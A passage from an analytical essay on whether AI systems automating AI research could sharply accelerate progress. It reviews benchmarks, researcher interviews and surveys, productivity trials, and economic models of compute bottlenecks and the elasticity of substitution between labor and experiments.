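TasteVal's 40 chip-hours are tiny compared with the final training run of GPT-4.5, which took an estimated 86 million or more. Small experiments can still produce useful ideas, as Peter Barnett's catalog of innovations showed, but they reveal little about advantages that grow with scale, like the Transformer's.

Performance also varies between kinds of research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development. It measured how much of the gap between a working program's score and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. On pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. A perfect score may be out of reach for people too, so these percentages don't show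 that the models are worse than human researchers. But the weak results on pre-training suggest that tasks that are easy to score may be a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

Comparing the tests with a list of what researchers actually do can reveal such gaps. Epoch AI has drawn up a first version of such a list, with more than 60 tasks in six categories, and rated how far current AI can automate each on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose agents speed up 50 of 60 equally long tasks a hundredfold, while people do the other ten at their old pace. A project that needs all 60 in sequence would finish only 5.7 times as fast, but a benchmark made up of the 50 faster tasks would show a hundredfold speedup.

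I think the scorable tests are good evidence that AI systems can now use a small amount of compute better than skilled people can when someone else has defined the problem. They are much weaker evidence about research with an uncertain goal. The open-ended tests cover that work better, but they have included only three research questions so far, and stronger models have appeared since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

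Larger tests would help, but they are expensive. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several universities, is preparing tasks that take between 5,800 and 20,900 H100-hours per attempt. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for chips, one attempt at the largest task would cost about $52,000. Testing 20 models six times each on that task, as they did on most TasteVal problems, would cost more than $6 million. Fewer attempts would make it harder to tell whether a model did better because of skill or luck.

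## What AI researchers and forecasters say when asked

Researchers at AI companies know which of their experiments are waiting for chips and which are waiting for somebody to write the code. Outsiders can't see this, so several organizations have asked people in the field how much faster they work with AI assistance, or how much faster they would work with far more help.

### A company with 900 times as much thinking

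Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee at a company. Each copy was as able as the original but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much thinking. It had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

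Most of the five said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so the copies would not bring an enormous speedup. Forethought summarizes the estimates as progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The table shows the individual answers as speedups.

| Researcher | A past project | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years of progress | 30 years or more |
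|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

The top of the range comes from one person. The answers also follow no common pattern. One would expect smaller speedups over longer periods, because a company that does ten years of work in three gets only three years' growth in chips. Researcher 4's speedups shrink in this way, but those of Researchers 1 and 5 grow. One interviewee expected a breakthrough comparable to the Transformer within three to ten years. The copies would reach it sooner, which could justify larger speedups over longer periods.

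The five disagreed much more about whether extra thinking could get around the shortage of chips. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at the smallest useful scale would speed up experimental work by 5%, and Researcher 3 said tenfold. Estimates of how much a whole project would gain from allocating people and chips better ran from 5% to 100-fold. One interviewee thought competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better could help a great deal. People can therefore agree that experiments are the main constraint and still assume very different elasticities of substitution (σ).

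The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks, and they think the group leans toward people who expect fast progress. People's hopes can also influence their guesses. One interviewee was glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because the idea of AI improving itself through software alone "just sounds terrifying".

### What a doubling is worth

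Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the program might go five times faster with ten times the compute, "or something like that". A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's forum post about their study guessed that Anthropic would do 1.18 times as much research with twice the chips, and 1.5 times as much with twice the researchers.

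The two guesses become comparable if every doubling multiplies progress by the same factor. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the Gemini researcher's factor per doubling is:

5^(1/3.32) = 1.62

In the other direction, the commenter's 1.18 per doubling becomes 1.18^3.32, or 1.7 times the progress from ten times the chips.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a third guess. It multiplies employees' working speed, raised to the power 0.55, by compute, raised to the power 0.45.

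| Who made the guess | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute | Twice the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini researcher | 1.62 | 5 | – |
| Forum commenter, on Anthropic | 1.18 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Redwood Research | 1.37 | 2.8 | 1.46 |

In the labor column, the commenter meant twice as many researchers, while Redwood Research meant the same researchers working twice as fast. Doubling speed should help more, because a larger staff has to divide up the work. Redwood also considers exponents as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 plausible for either input.

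The first two guesses differ enough to change what a company should do. If the Gemini researcher is right, and doubling everything at most doubles progress, then doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by at most 23%, because 2/1.62 is 1.23. The commenter expects 50%. With 100 times as many researchers and the same chips, progress would be at most four times as fast by the first guess and about 15 times as fast by the second. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, since the Gemini researcher was probably also thinking of larger training runs.

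The commenter noticed that the guess conflicts with Anthropic's spending. A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. The guess implies that Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the commenter believed that it spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold discrepancy. Using OpenAI's 2024 figures instead, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, would reduce the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold. The guess may be wrong. But spending may also be a poor guide to what each input adds, because companies buy chips to earn revenue as well as to do research, and new employees require managers' time as well as wages. In that case, economists who weight inputs by spending are mismeasuring research effort.

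### Self-reported gains from AI assistance

People who already work with AI can report how much it has sped them up. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for how much faster they worked was 3 times.

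AI can raise the speed of work much more than its value, because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand, and AI helps with nothing else. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI, but the website may be worth very little. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) finds time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks that seven staff members did with an AI agent, and treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain.

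Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. Their median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 was a doubling of productivity, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In April 2026, the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had raised productivity to about 4 times its level without the model. But in February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the total speedup from coding models at only 15% to 20%.

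These figures may measure different things. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic did not publish the question it asked. A fourfold gain could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without it. Even in the first case, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because it also depends on compute. By Redwood's formula, algorithms would improve 2.15 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood guesses that employees effectively work 1.55 times as fast, which by the same method speeds up progress by 18%, within Amodei's range.

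Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research thinks about fivefold would be enough. So even if everyone agreed on how much AI helps each employee, they would still disagree about how much labor contributes to progress.

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. A reanalysis, *Modelling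 variation in the METR uplift study*, found the data compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns, so the 19% is uncertain. But the developers' error about their own work is still a reason to be wary of survey answers.

The tools have improved since then. In a later METR experiment, which began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, although the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers this estimate unreliable because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the true saving is probably larger. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

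The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Measured output is a partial check on what people say. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that these contributors used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under a standard formula, each researcher is then √8, or 2.8, times as productive. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, as METR's trial loosely suggests, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5,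 though others at METR disagree. A gain of about 2 is therefore easier to defend than one of 4, but the amount of code merged doesn't measure how many of the new programs were worth writing.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked forecasters how likely a much larger speedup was, one in which AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The median probability was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

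Both groups doubted that the growth of computing hardware would speed up much, so better algorithms would have to provide nearly all of the acceleration. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, they would have to improve four times as fast to triple the overall pace.

METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI systems had outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. Most of the initial disagreement was apparently about whether AI would become that capable. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained very doubtful even then.

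There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude on other questions, so a few different answers could change the medians substantially. The forecasts are also more than a year old. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. His forecast is about automation, and fully automated research could still be slow if experiments held it back.

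### Why people misjudge large changes

Researchers know what limits them today, but they haven't experienced what would limit them with ten times the staff. Suppose ten researchers design 20 experiments a week, and their chips can run 24. Their manager would rightly say that the laboratory needs more people, because an eleventh researcher would add two experiments a week. But 12 researchers would use all the chips' capacity, so with 100 the laboratory would still run only 24 experiments a week, 20% more than at the start.

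The mistake can also go the other way, because a hundred researchers might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, and a manager who has never had spare researchers can't know how much they would achieve. The forum commenter's guess shows how unsafe it is to extend an answer about small changes to large ones. If each doubling made progress 1.5 times as fast, Forethought's 900-fold increase would make it 53 times as fast, far above the interviewees' range.

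METR (2026) tried to supply some of the missing experience with a two-hour role-play. Three of its researchers did their usual planning while pretending to have AI systems that could complete tasks of about 200 hours. The organizer guessed that research would go about three times as fast, with people spending most of their time understanding or checking the results. Role-play can help participants notice new constraints like these, but they still have to invent the results of their experiments.

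Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers about the effect of doubling the researchers, the compute or both. This question is closer to what managers know. The managers' answer about doubling both is essential because it shows how much duplicated work they expect, which λ measures.

Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort makes the answers easy to interpret. If the speedup from doubling researchers multiplied by the speedup from doubling compute is larger than the speedup from doubling both, the inputs are substitutes. If the product is smaller, they are complements, and if the two are equal, σ is 1. For example, if a manager expects a speedup of 1.3 from doubling either input alone, the product is 1.69. The inputs would then be substitutes if the manager expected a speedup of 1.6 from doubling both, and complements if the manager expected 1.9. The forum commenter's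 guesses multiply to 1.77, but without a guess for doubling both, we can't tell whether they imply substitutes or complements.

The question should define "compute" as chips for experiments only, since a company could also use extra chips to run more AI researchers. It should specify that the additional people are as able as the present staff, or the answers will mix the effects of numbers and quality. It should also ask managers about a tenfold increase, because σ may change as one input grows much more than the other. METR recommends asking managers rather than individual employees about gains from AI, since managers' views may be less biased. A company could check its managers' judgment by recording their answers before it changes a team's staff or chips, then comparing those answers with the results.

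## Models of AI research: can thinking replace experiments?

An AI company could soon have a hundred times as much thinking as today and hardly any more chips, and no manager has ever run such a laboratory. To estimate what it could achieve, economists use the formula that Whitfill and Wu fitted to AI companies' spending:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, γ is the weight on compute, and L is labor, which now includes AI researchers. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same however much of each input the company has. At σ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so they use its limit, the Cobb-Douglas form F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

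### More labor with the same chips

Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and only labor grows, by a factor of ten. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its starting level. If σ is 1, it rises to √10, or 3.2 times. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5·√10)², or 4.3 times.

| Growth of labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
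|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1 because the labor term has a negative exponent and shrinks toward zero as labor grows, leaving only the compute term, which doesn't change. When σ is above 1, the labor term eventually becomes much larger than the compute term, so effort grows in proportion to labor. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and about zero, span the table's full range.

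The ceiling also depends on γ, the percentage gain in effort from 1% more compute at the starting point. If a company divides its budget well, γ equals compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at 59% to 75% for OpenAI. If γ is two thirds and σ is 0.5, unlimited labor would raise effort only 1.5-fold. Duplicated work shrinks the gains further, because the speed of progress depends on F^λ. If λ is 0.5, a 30-fold rise in effort makes progress only 5.5 times as fast.

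### When progress keeps accelerating

Labor growth, so far taken as given, has a cause in Whitfill and Wu's model: better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Human staff soon make up a negligible part of the total, and labor then grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency, A. The model holds all computing power constant, so any acceleration must come from software.

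The speed of progress is still θ · A^φ · F^λ. If this works out as A raised to some power, percentage growth rises over time only when the power is above 1. Past discoveries contribute φ to the power, and F^λ contributes an amount that depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect of A on research effort in the long run | Condition for explosive growth | Left-hand side if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, γ = 0.5 |
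|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | None, because effort reaches its ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.5 |
| σ = 1 | Effort grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.85 |
| σ above 1 | Effort grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |

With these exponents, progress would accelerate without end only if σ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the first row implausible. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for explosive growth, even without AI.

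When φ is below 1, the condition in the last row is equivalent to the return to research, r, being above 1. At σ = 1, r multiplied by 1−γ must be above 1, so if compute has a weight of two thirds, r must exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, well below this threshold, as they point out. Forecasters often assume this middle case, σ = 1. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, assumes it for labor and compute.

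These conditions describe the long run, and a lot can happen before research effort nears its ceiling. At any moment, progress is speeding up if r · s is above 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when labor rises by 1%. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5. If σ is below 1, s then falls as labor becomes abundant.

Even if compute eventually becomes a bottleneck, how soon it does so matters a great deal. Suppose AI research had the exponents that fit chip density, with φ at 0.8, λ at 1 and therefore r at 5. With σ at 0.83, progress would accelerate until efficiency and labor had both grown about 1,000-fold. The percentage growth rate would peak at 2.6 times its starting level and then decline. With σ at 0.5, the acceleration would end after a fourfold gain in efficiency, and the growth rate would peak at only 1.2 times its starting level.

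### The case for a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that it would be soon. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that acceleration through software alone was about as likely as not, provided that researchers' effort was the only input. It now thinks this condition is probably false, because it believes research needs both thinking and data from experiments. Of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI concedes that this pattern can't show how far thinking could replace experiments.

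If the two are complements, they write, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". The company would then need more chips. AI could help speed up chip production, but only after companies throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably their suppliers, had adopted it.

Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looks at other industries. One study estimated σ at 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI says a value this low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It doesn't show the calculation, but the condition on r · s gives a similar answer. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, progress would never accelerate if r were below 2. It would accelerate until efficiency had grown fivefold if r were 3, and 25-fold if r were 5. The acceleration would end before a tenfold improvement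 for any r up to about 3.7, a range that includes the central estimates for all five kinds of software that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied.

They also appeal to history. Software libraries, and later language models, have taken over much of the programming that research requires, and machines have taken over much of the physical work in laboratories, yet science did not speed up dramatically. This suggests that the remaining tasks held it back, but those tasks need not have been experiments. The writers acknowledge this and call all their evidence low-quality. They can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but think people should treat acceleration through software alone as unlikely until there is better evidence. A newsletter essay, Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives the same reason for doubt and adds another, a shortage of real-world data.

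### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the bottleneck one of the strongest objections to rapid acceleration, but he does not think estimates from manufacturing can establish it. He was told that economists' estimates of σ across the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Economists often estimate σ from situations where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

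Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. To explain this, Davidson cites Charles Jones's suggestion that a sudden influx of workers has too few machines at first, but that people eventually invent production methods that suit the new ratio of workers to machines. This took decades in the past, but Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

He adds that an unlimited number of AI researchers could work through every calculation of an experiment in their heads, and so would need no experimental compute. This is true in principle but doesn't help much in practice, because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation to imagine an experiment than to run it.

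Manufacturing estimates also count workers without measuring their ability. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all researchers were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times faster. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, even an unlimited number of ordinary researchers would achieve only a fivefold speedup. If the guess is roughly right, either σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing, or better researchers can make progress that more researchers can't. But the survey was small, and none of the respondents has seen a company staffed this way.

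Davidson's most persuasive argument is that researchers with more time to think could get more out of the same compute. They could test ideas on smaller models, design each experiment to answer more questions, stop unpromising runs early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. The savings multiply. If smaller tests cut the compute per experiment fourfold, early stopping halves it and better choices save a third of what remains, each chip supports 12 times as many useful experiments.

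Only the last of these savings has much direct evidence. In the tests of AI researchers, more thought and better choices made experimental compute 1.4 to 1.6 times as productive. Davidson recognizes that skeptics can also reply that each saving has a limit. Once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible, each new discovery still takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows.

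Davidson thinks a ceiling on progress of ten times today's speed is implausible, and a ceiling of 30 times somewhat implausible. He therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of 32. But if compute has a weight of two thirds, the same σ gives a ceiling of only 7.6, which he would reject. His estimate of σ thus depends heavily on a weight he assumed for convenience.

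He concludes that compute is unlikely to block the early stages, because values of σ within his range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too generous, because after only a 1,000-fold increase in labor, research effort is ten times as high with σ at 0.83 and 32 times as high with σ at 1. Davidson's overall estimate is more cautious, with a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

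### The formula is symmetric

If more labor soon stops helping when compute is fixed, more compute must also soon stop helping when labor is fixed. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, unlimited chips would raise a company's research effort only fivefold if it kept the same researchers. This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, because compute has grown far more than the number of researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is at least a millionfold in ten years. Suppose experimental compute also grew a millionfold, while labor grew a hundredfold. If 1% more of either input adds equally to research effort today, then 1% more labor would have added only 0.02% ten years ago, and companies would have been foolish to hire anyone. If the two inputs instead added equally ten years ago, then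 1% more compute would add only 0.02% today, and companies would be foolish to keep buying chips.

Neither is believable, so the simplest version of the argument, which uses raw compute and a σ of 0.7, is probably wrong. Raising σ to 0.83 changes the figure from 0.02% to 0.14%, which is much less absurd. The objection is therefore stronger against σ values from manufacturing than against Davidson's.

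Defenders of the bottleneck could drop the assumption that compute and labor limit progress in the same way. Extra chips may always help, because the same staff can run larger experiments, but extra thought may become useless once the experiments are as well designed as they can be. A formula with that property would be consistent with the past growth of compute and still cap what labor alone can contribute. Defenders could also keep the original formula and change the quantities they put into it.

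### Experiments that grow with the models

The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute. If research compute and the size of training runs both grow a millionfold, the number of these experiments stays the same.

This makes the model much easier to reconcile with the past. In the example above, labor has grown 100-fold relative to experiments, whereas in the earlier version compute had grown 10,000-fold relative to labor. With σ at 0.7, ten years ago 1% more experiments would have added 0.12% to research effort, which is low but not ridiculous. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives this version some support, because it finds that the largest past advances in algorithms depended on large amounts of compute.

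Davidson objects to the argument that near-frontier experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. However, a single company can keep up its number of experiments by spending more, even while the world's total falls. Ho and Whitfill also think the evidence that algorithms have improved at a constant rate is quite weak.

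Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. Based on limited data, they think software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments will need this, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests and may get better at it.

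Training runs stop growing, though, when a company has no new chips and doesn't take any from other uses. Near-frontier experiments then stop needing more compute, so the company can run the same number every year. The growth in compute per experiment, which mattered so much in Whitfill and Wu's historical data, disappears. But if σ is below 1, a constant number of experiments still caps research effort, so near-frontier experiments could still be a bottleneck, although not one that tightens as models improve.

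Whether better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute depends on what researchers need to learn from each one. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient. If an informative test must use 1% of the compute of the final training run, the company can run only as many tests as before, though both the tests and the final run produce better models. If a test only has to produce a model as capable as last year's, it takes half the compute, and the company can run twice as many.

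In that second case, whether progress keeps accelerating doesn't depend on σ. The company's AI researchers and experiments both double in number whenever efficiency doubles. The formula has constant returns, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whether they are substitutes or complements. The condition for explosive growth is then φ + λ > 1, even if σ is zero and thinking can't replace experiments at all.

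Davidson makes this point, writing that the bottleneck is the number of experiments, not compute. This probably holds for some kinds of research but not others. A better way to filter training data may show its value on a model of fixed ability, but an idea like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, could look useless as tests get smaller. If a 1% gain in efficiency allows m% more useful experiments, where m is between 0 and 1, the condition for σ below 1 becomes φ + mλ > 1.

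### Jones's equation with constant compute

Another way to model the problem leaves out the constant-elasticity formula and changes Jones's equation directly. In its simplest form, from Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI labor is the compute available to run AI systems, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. If that is the only labor, and the only input, the equation becomes:

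dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(φ+λ)

Compute affects the speed of progress but not whether progress accelerates. With λ at 0.7, a company with half the chips would progress 38% more slowly at any given level of efficiency, but it would pass through the same stages. There is no ceiling, because the equation has no term for experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses an equation in which better algorithms come from experimental compute and existing knowledge, with no separate role for labor. If experimental compute stops growing and φ is below 1, percentage growth slows, however many AI researchers the company has. Both equations can fit the past reasonably well because labor and compute grew together, but they give opposite forecasts for a company with many new AI researchers and no new chips.

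A more general equation includes both inputs and lets better algorithms improve each of them:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (A^m · K)^a · (A^n · L)^b

K is now the number of chips used for experiments, and L is the number that run AI researchers. The exponents a and b describe how much each input matters. As before, m is the percentage rise in useful experiments from a 1% gain in efficiency, and n is the corresponding rise in useful labor. If n is 1, better algorithms only provide more copies of the same researcher. If n is above 1, the copies also become more capable. Since K and L stay constant, the speed of progress depends on A raised to the power φ + ma + nb, and progress accelerates if that exponent is above 1.

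The table shows what this means if φ is 0.5 and a and b are both 0.35. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency is initially growing threefold a year. If that rate stayed constant, a 1,000-fold gain would take 6.3 years.

| What better algorithms provide | m | n | Power of A | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More AI researchers | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 11 years |
| More AI researchers and more experiments | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 years |
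| More and abler AI researchers | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.4 years |

The last row shows where this model differs most from one with a ceiling. In this model, large enough gains in ability can always make up for a lack of experiments, whereas with σ below 1 and a fixed number of experiments, even the most brilliant AI researchers eventually add nothing. But this result comes from the form of the equation, because multiplying the inputs together assumes that σ is 1, which Epoch AI's writers doubt. An economist could instead put the constant-elasticity formula inside the equation, as Whitfill and Wu do, and still let ability and experiments improve with A.

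Simulations depend on the same choice. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experimental compute constant and lets labor grow in proportion to software quality. It estimates a chance of about 60% that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than one year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in ability. In its model, gains in ability reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. It covers only the substitution of AI for human thinking and leaves a full account of compute to later research.

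In such equations, efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date if the power of A is above 1. Ord warns against taking this literally. For anything like it to happen, the time a company needs to develop one AI system and start using it to build the next would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. Ord expects very fast growth to end once this time can't get any shorter.

### Measurements that would separate the views

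The randomized experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would need to compare very different amounts of compute or labor. If labor and compute have equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, and no laboratory could measure its progress precisely enough to detect the difference. Increasing labor a hundredfold raises effort twofold when σ is 0.5 and 30-fold when it is 2. A company can't give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could run a hundred times as many AI researchers, as long as they and the experiments used separate chips.

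The company would also need to increase labor and experimental compute together, or it could mistake duplicated work for a shortage of compute. Suppose a hundred times the labor makes progress five times as fast. That result fits a λ of 1, with research effort up fivefold and σ about 0.8, but it also fits a λ of 0.5, with effort up 25-fold and σ well above 1. When both inputs grow tenfold, effort rises tenfold whatever σ is, so the company can work out λ from the change in speed.

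Such an experiment would still not show whether tests have to grow with the models. Ho and Whitfill suggest studying this with scaling experiments, which check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A company could take 20 changes to its training method whose effect at full size it already knows, and find the smallest test that would have identified the best ones. It would then repeat this for a final run that used ten times as much compute. If the smallest reliable test also became ten times as large, the near-frontier version would be right for that kind of change. If it stayed the same size, each chip could run as many useful tests as before.

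To learn whether better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, the company would compare older and newer algorithms while keeping the size of the final run constant. This effect is m in the equations above, and it matters most for a company without new chips.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data. If data explained most of that progress, they would be less confident in a software-driven acceleration, although AI systems can help to filter data and create new problems to train on. Researchers could test this in a controlled experiment by training both old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If the old algorithms did nearly as well as the new ones on the new data, research effort on algorithms alone would poorly predict how fast AI could improve.

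## Models of AI research: how much a growing number of AI researchers adds

Better algorithms make AI models more capable and cheaper to run, so a company that uses AI for research gets more research from the same chips. That research leads to still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues explain that each round of improvement may be smaller than the last, even if AI does all the research. An "intelligence explosion" therefore doesn't necessarily follow from a machine able to design better machines, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

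Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 10% more efficient. If each gain leads to another half as large, the next gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, and all the gains, including the first, add up to about 20%. If each gain leads to one 1.2 times as large, the next are 12% and 14.4%, and progress keeps speeding up.

### The condition for acceleration

Let v be the number of points a model gains on some scale of capability when algorithmic efficiency (A) grows 2.72-fold, which is one unit on the natural logarithmic scale. Let u be the proportional rise in research effort (F) from each additional point. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. When A rises by 1%, the first factor lowers the growth rate by (1−φ)%. The same 1% makes models more capable, which raises research effort by u·v% and the growth rate by λ·u·v%. Growth therefore speeds up if λ·u·v is greater than 1−φ. Dividing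 by 1−φ turns this into a condition on the return to research, r:

r · u · v > 1

One small factor can keep the product small even when another factor is large. For example, if models become much more capable but researchers still spend most of their time waiting for experiments, u is small and so is the product.

### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimated these numbers in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale of general ability. Models trained with 2.72 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as doubling compute, so v is 6.5. They set r to 1 because they assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year.

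If r is 1, research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency for progress to keep its pace. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 4.5 points must at least double research effort. That means u must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

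To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The difference is 16 points. They assumed that AI had not yet raised productivity in early 2025, and that it had since raised it fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. The gain per point is then:

u = ln(4)/16 = 0.087

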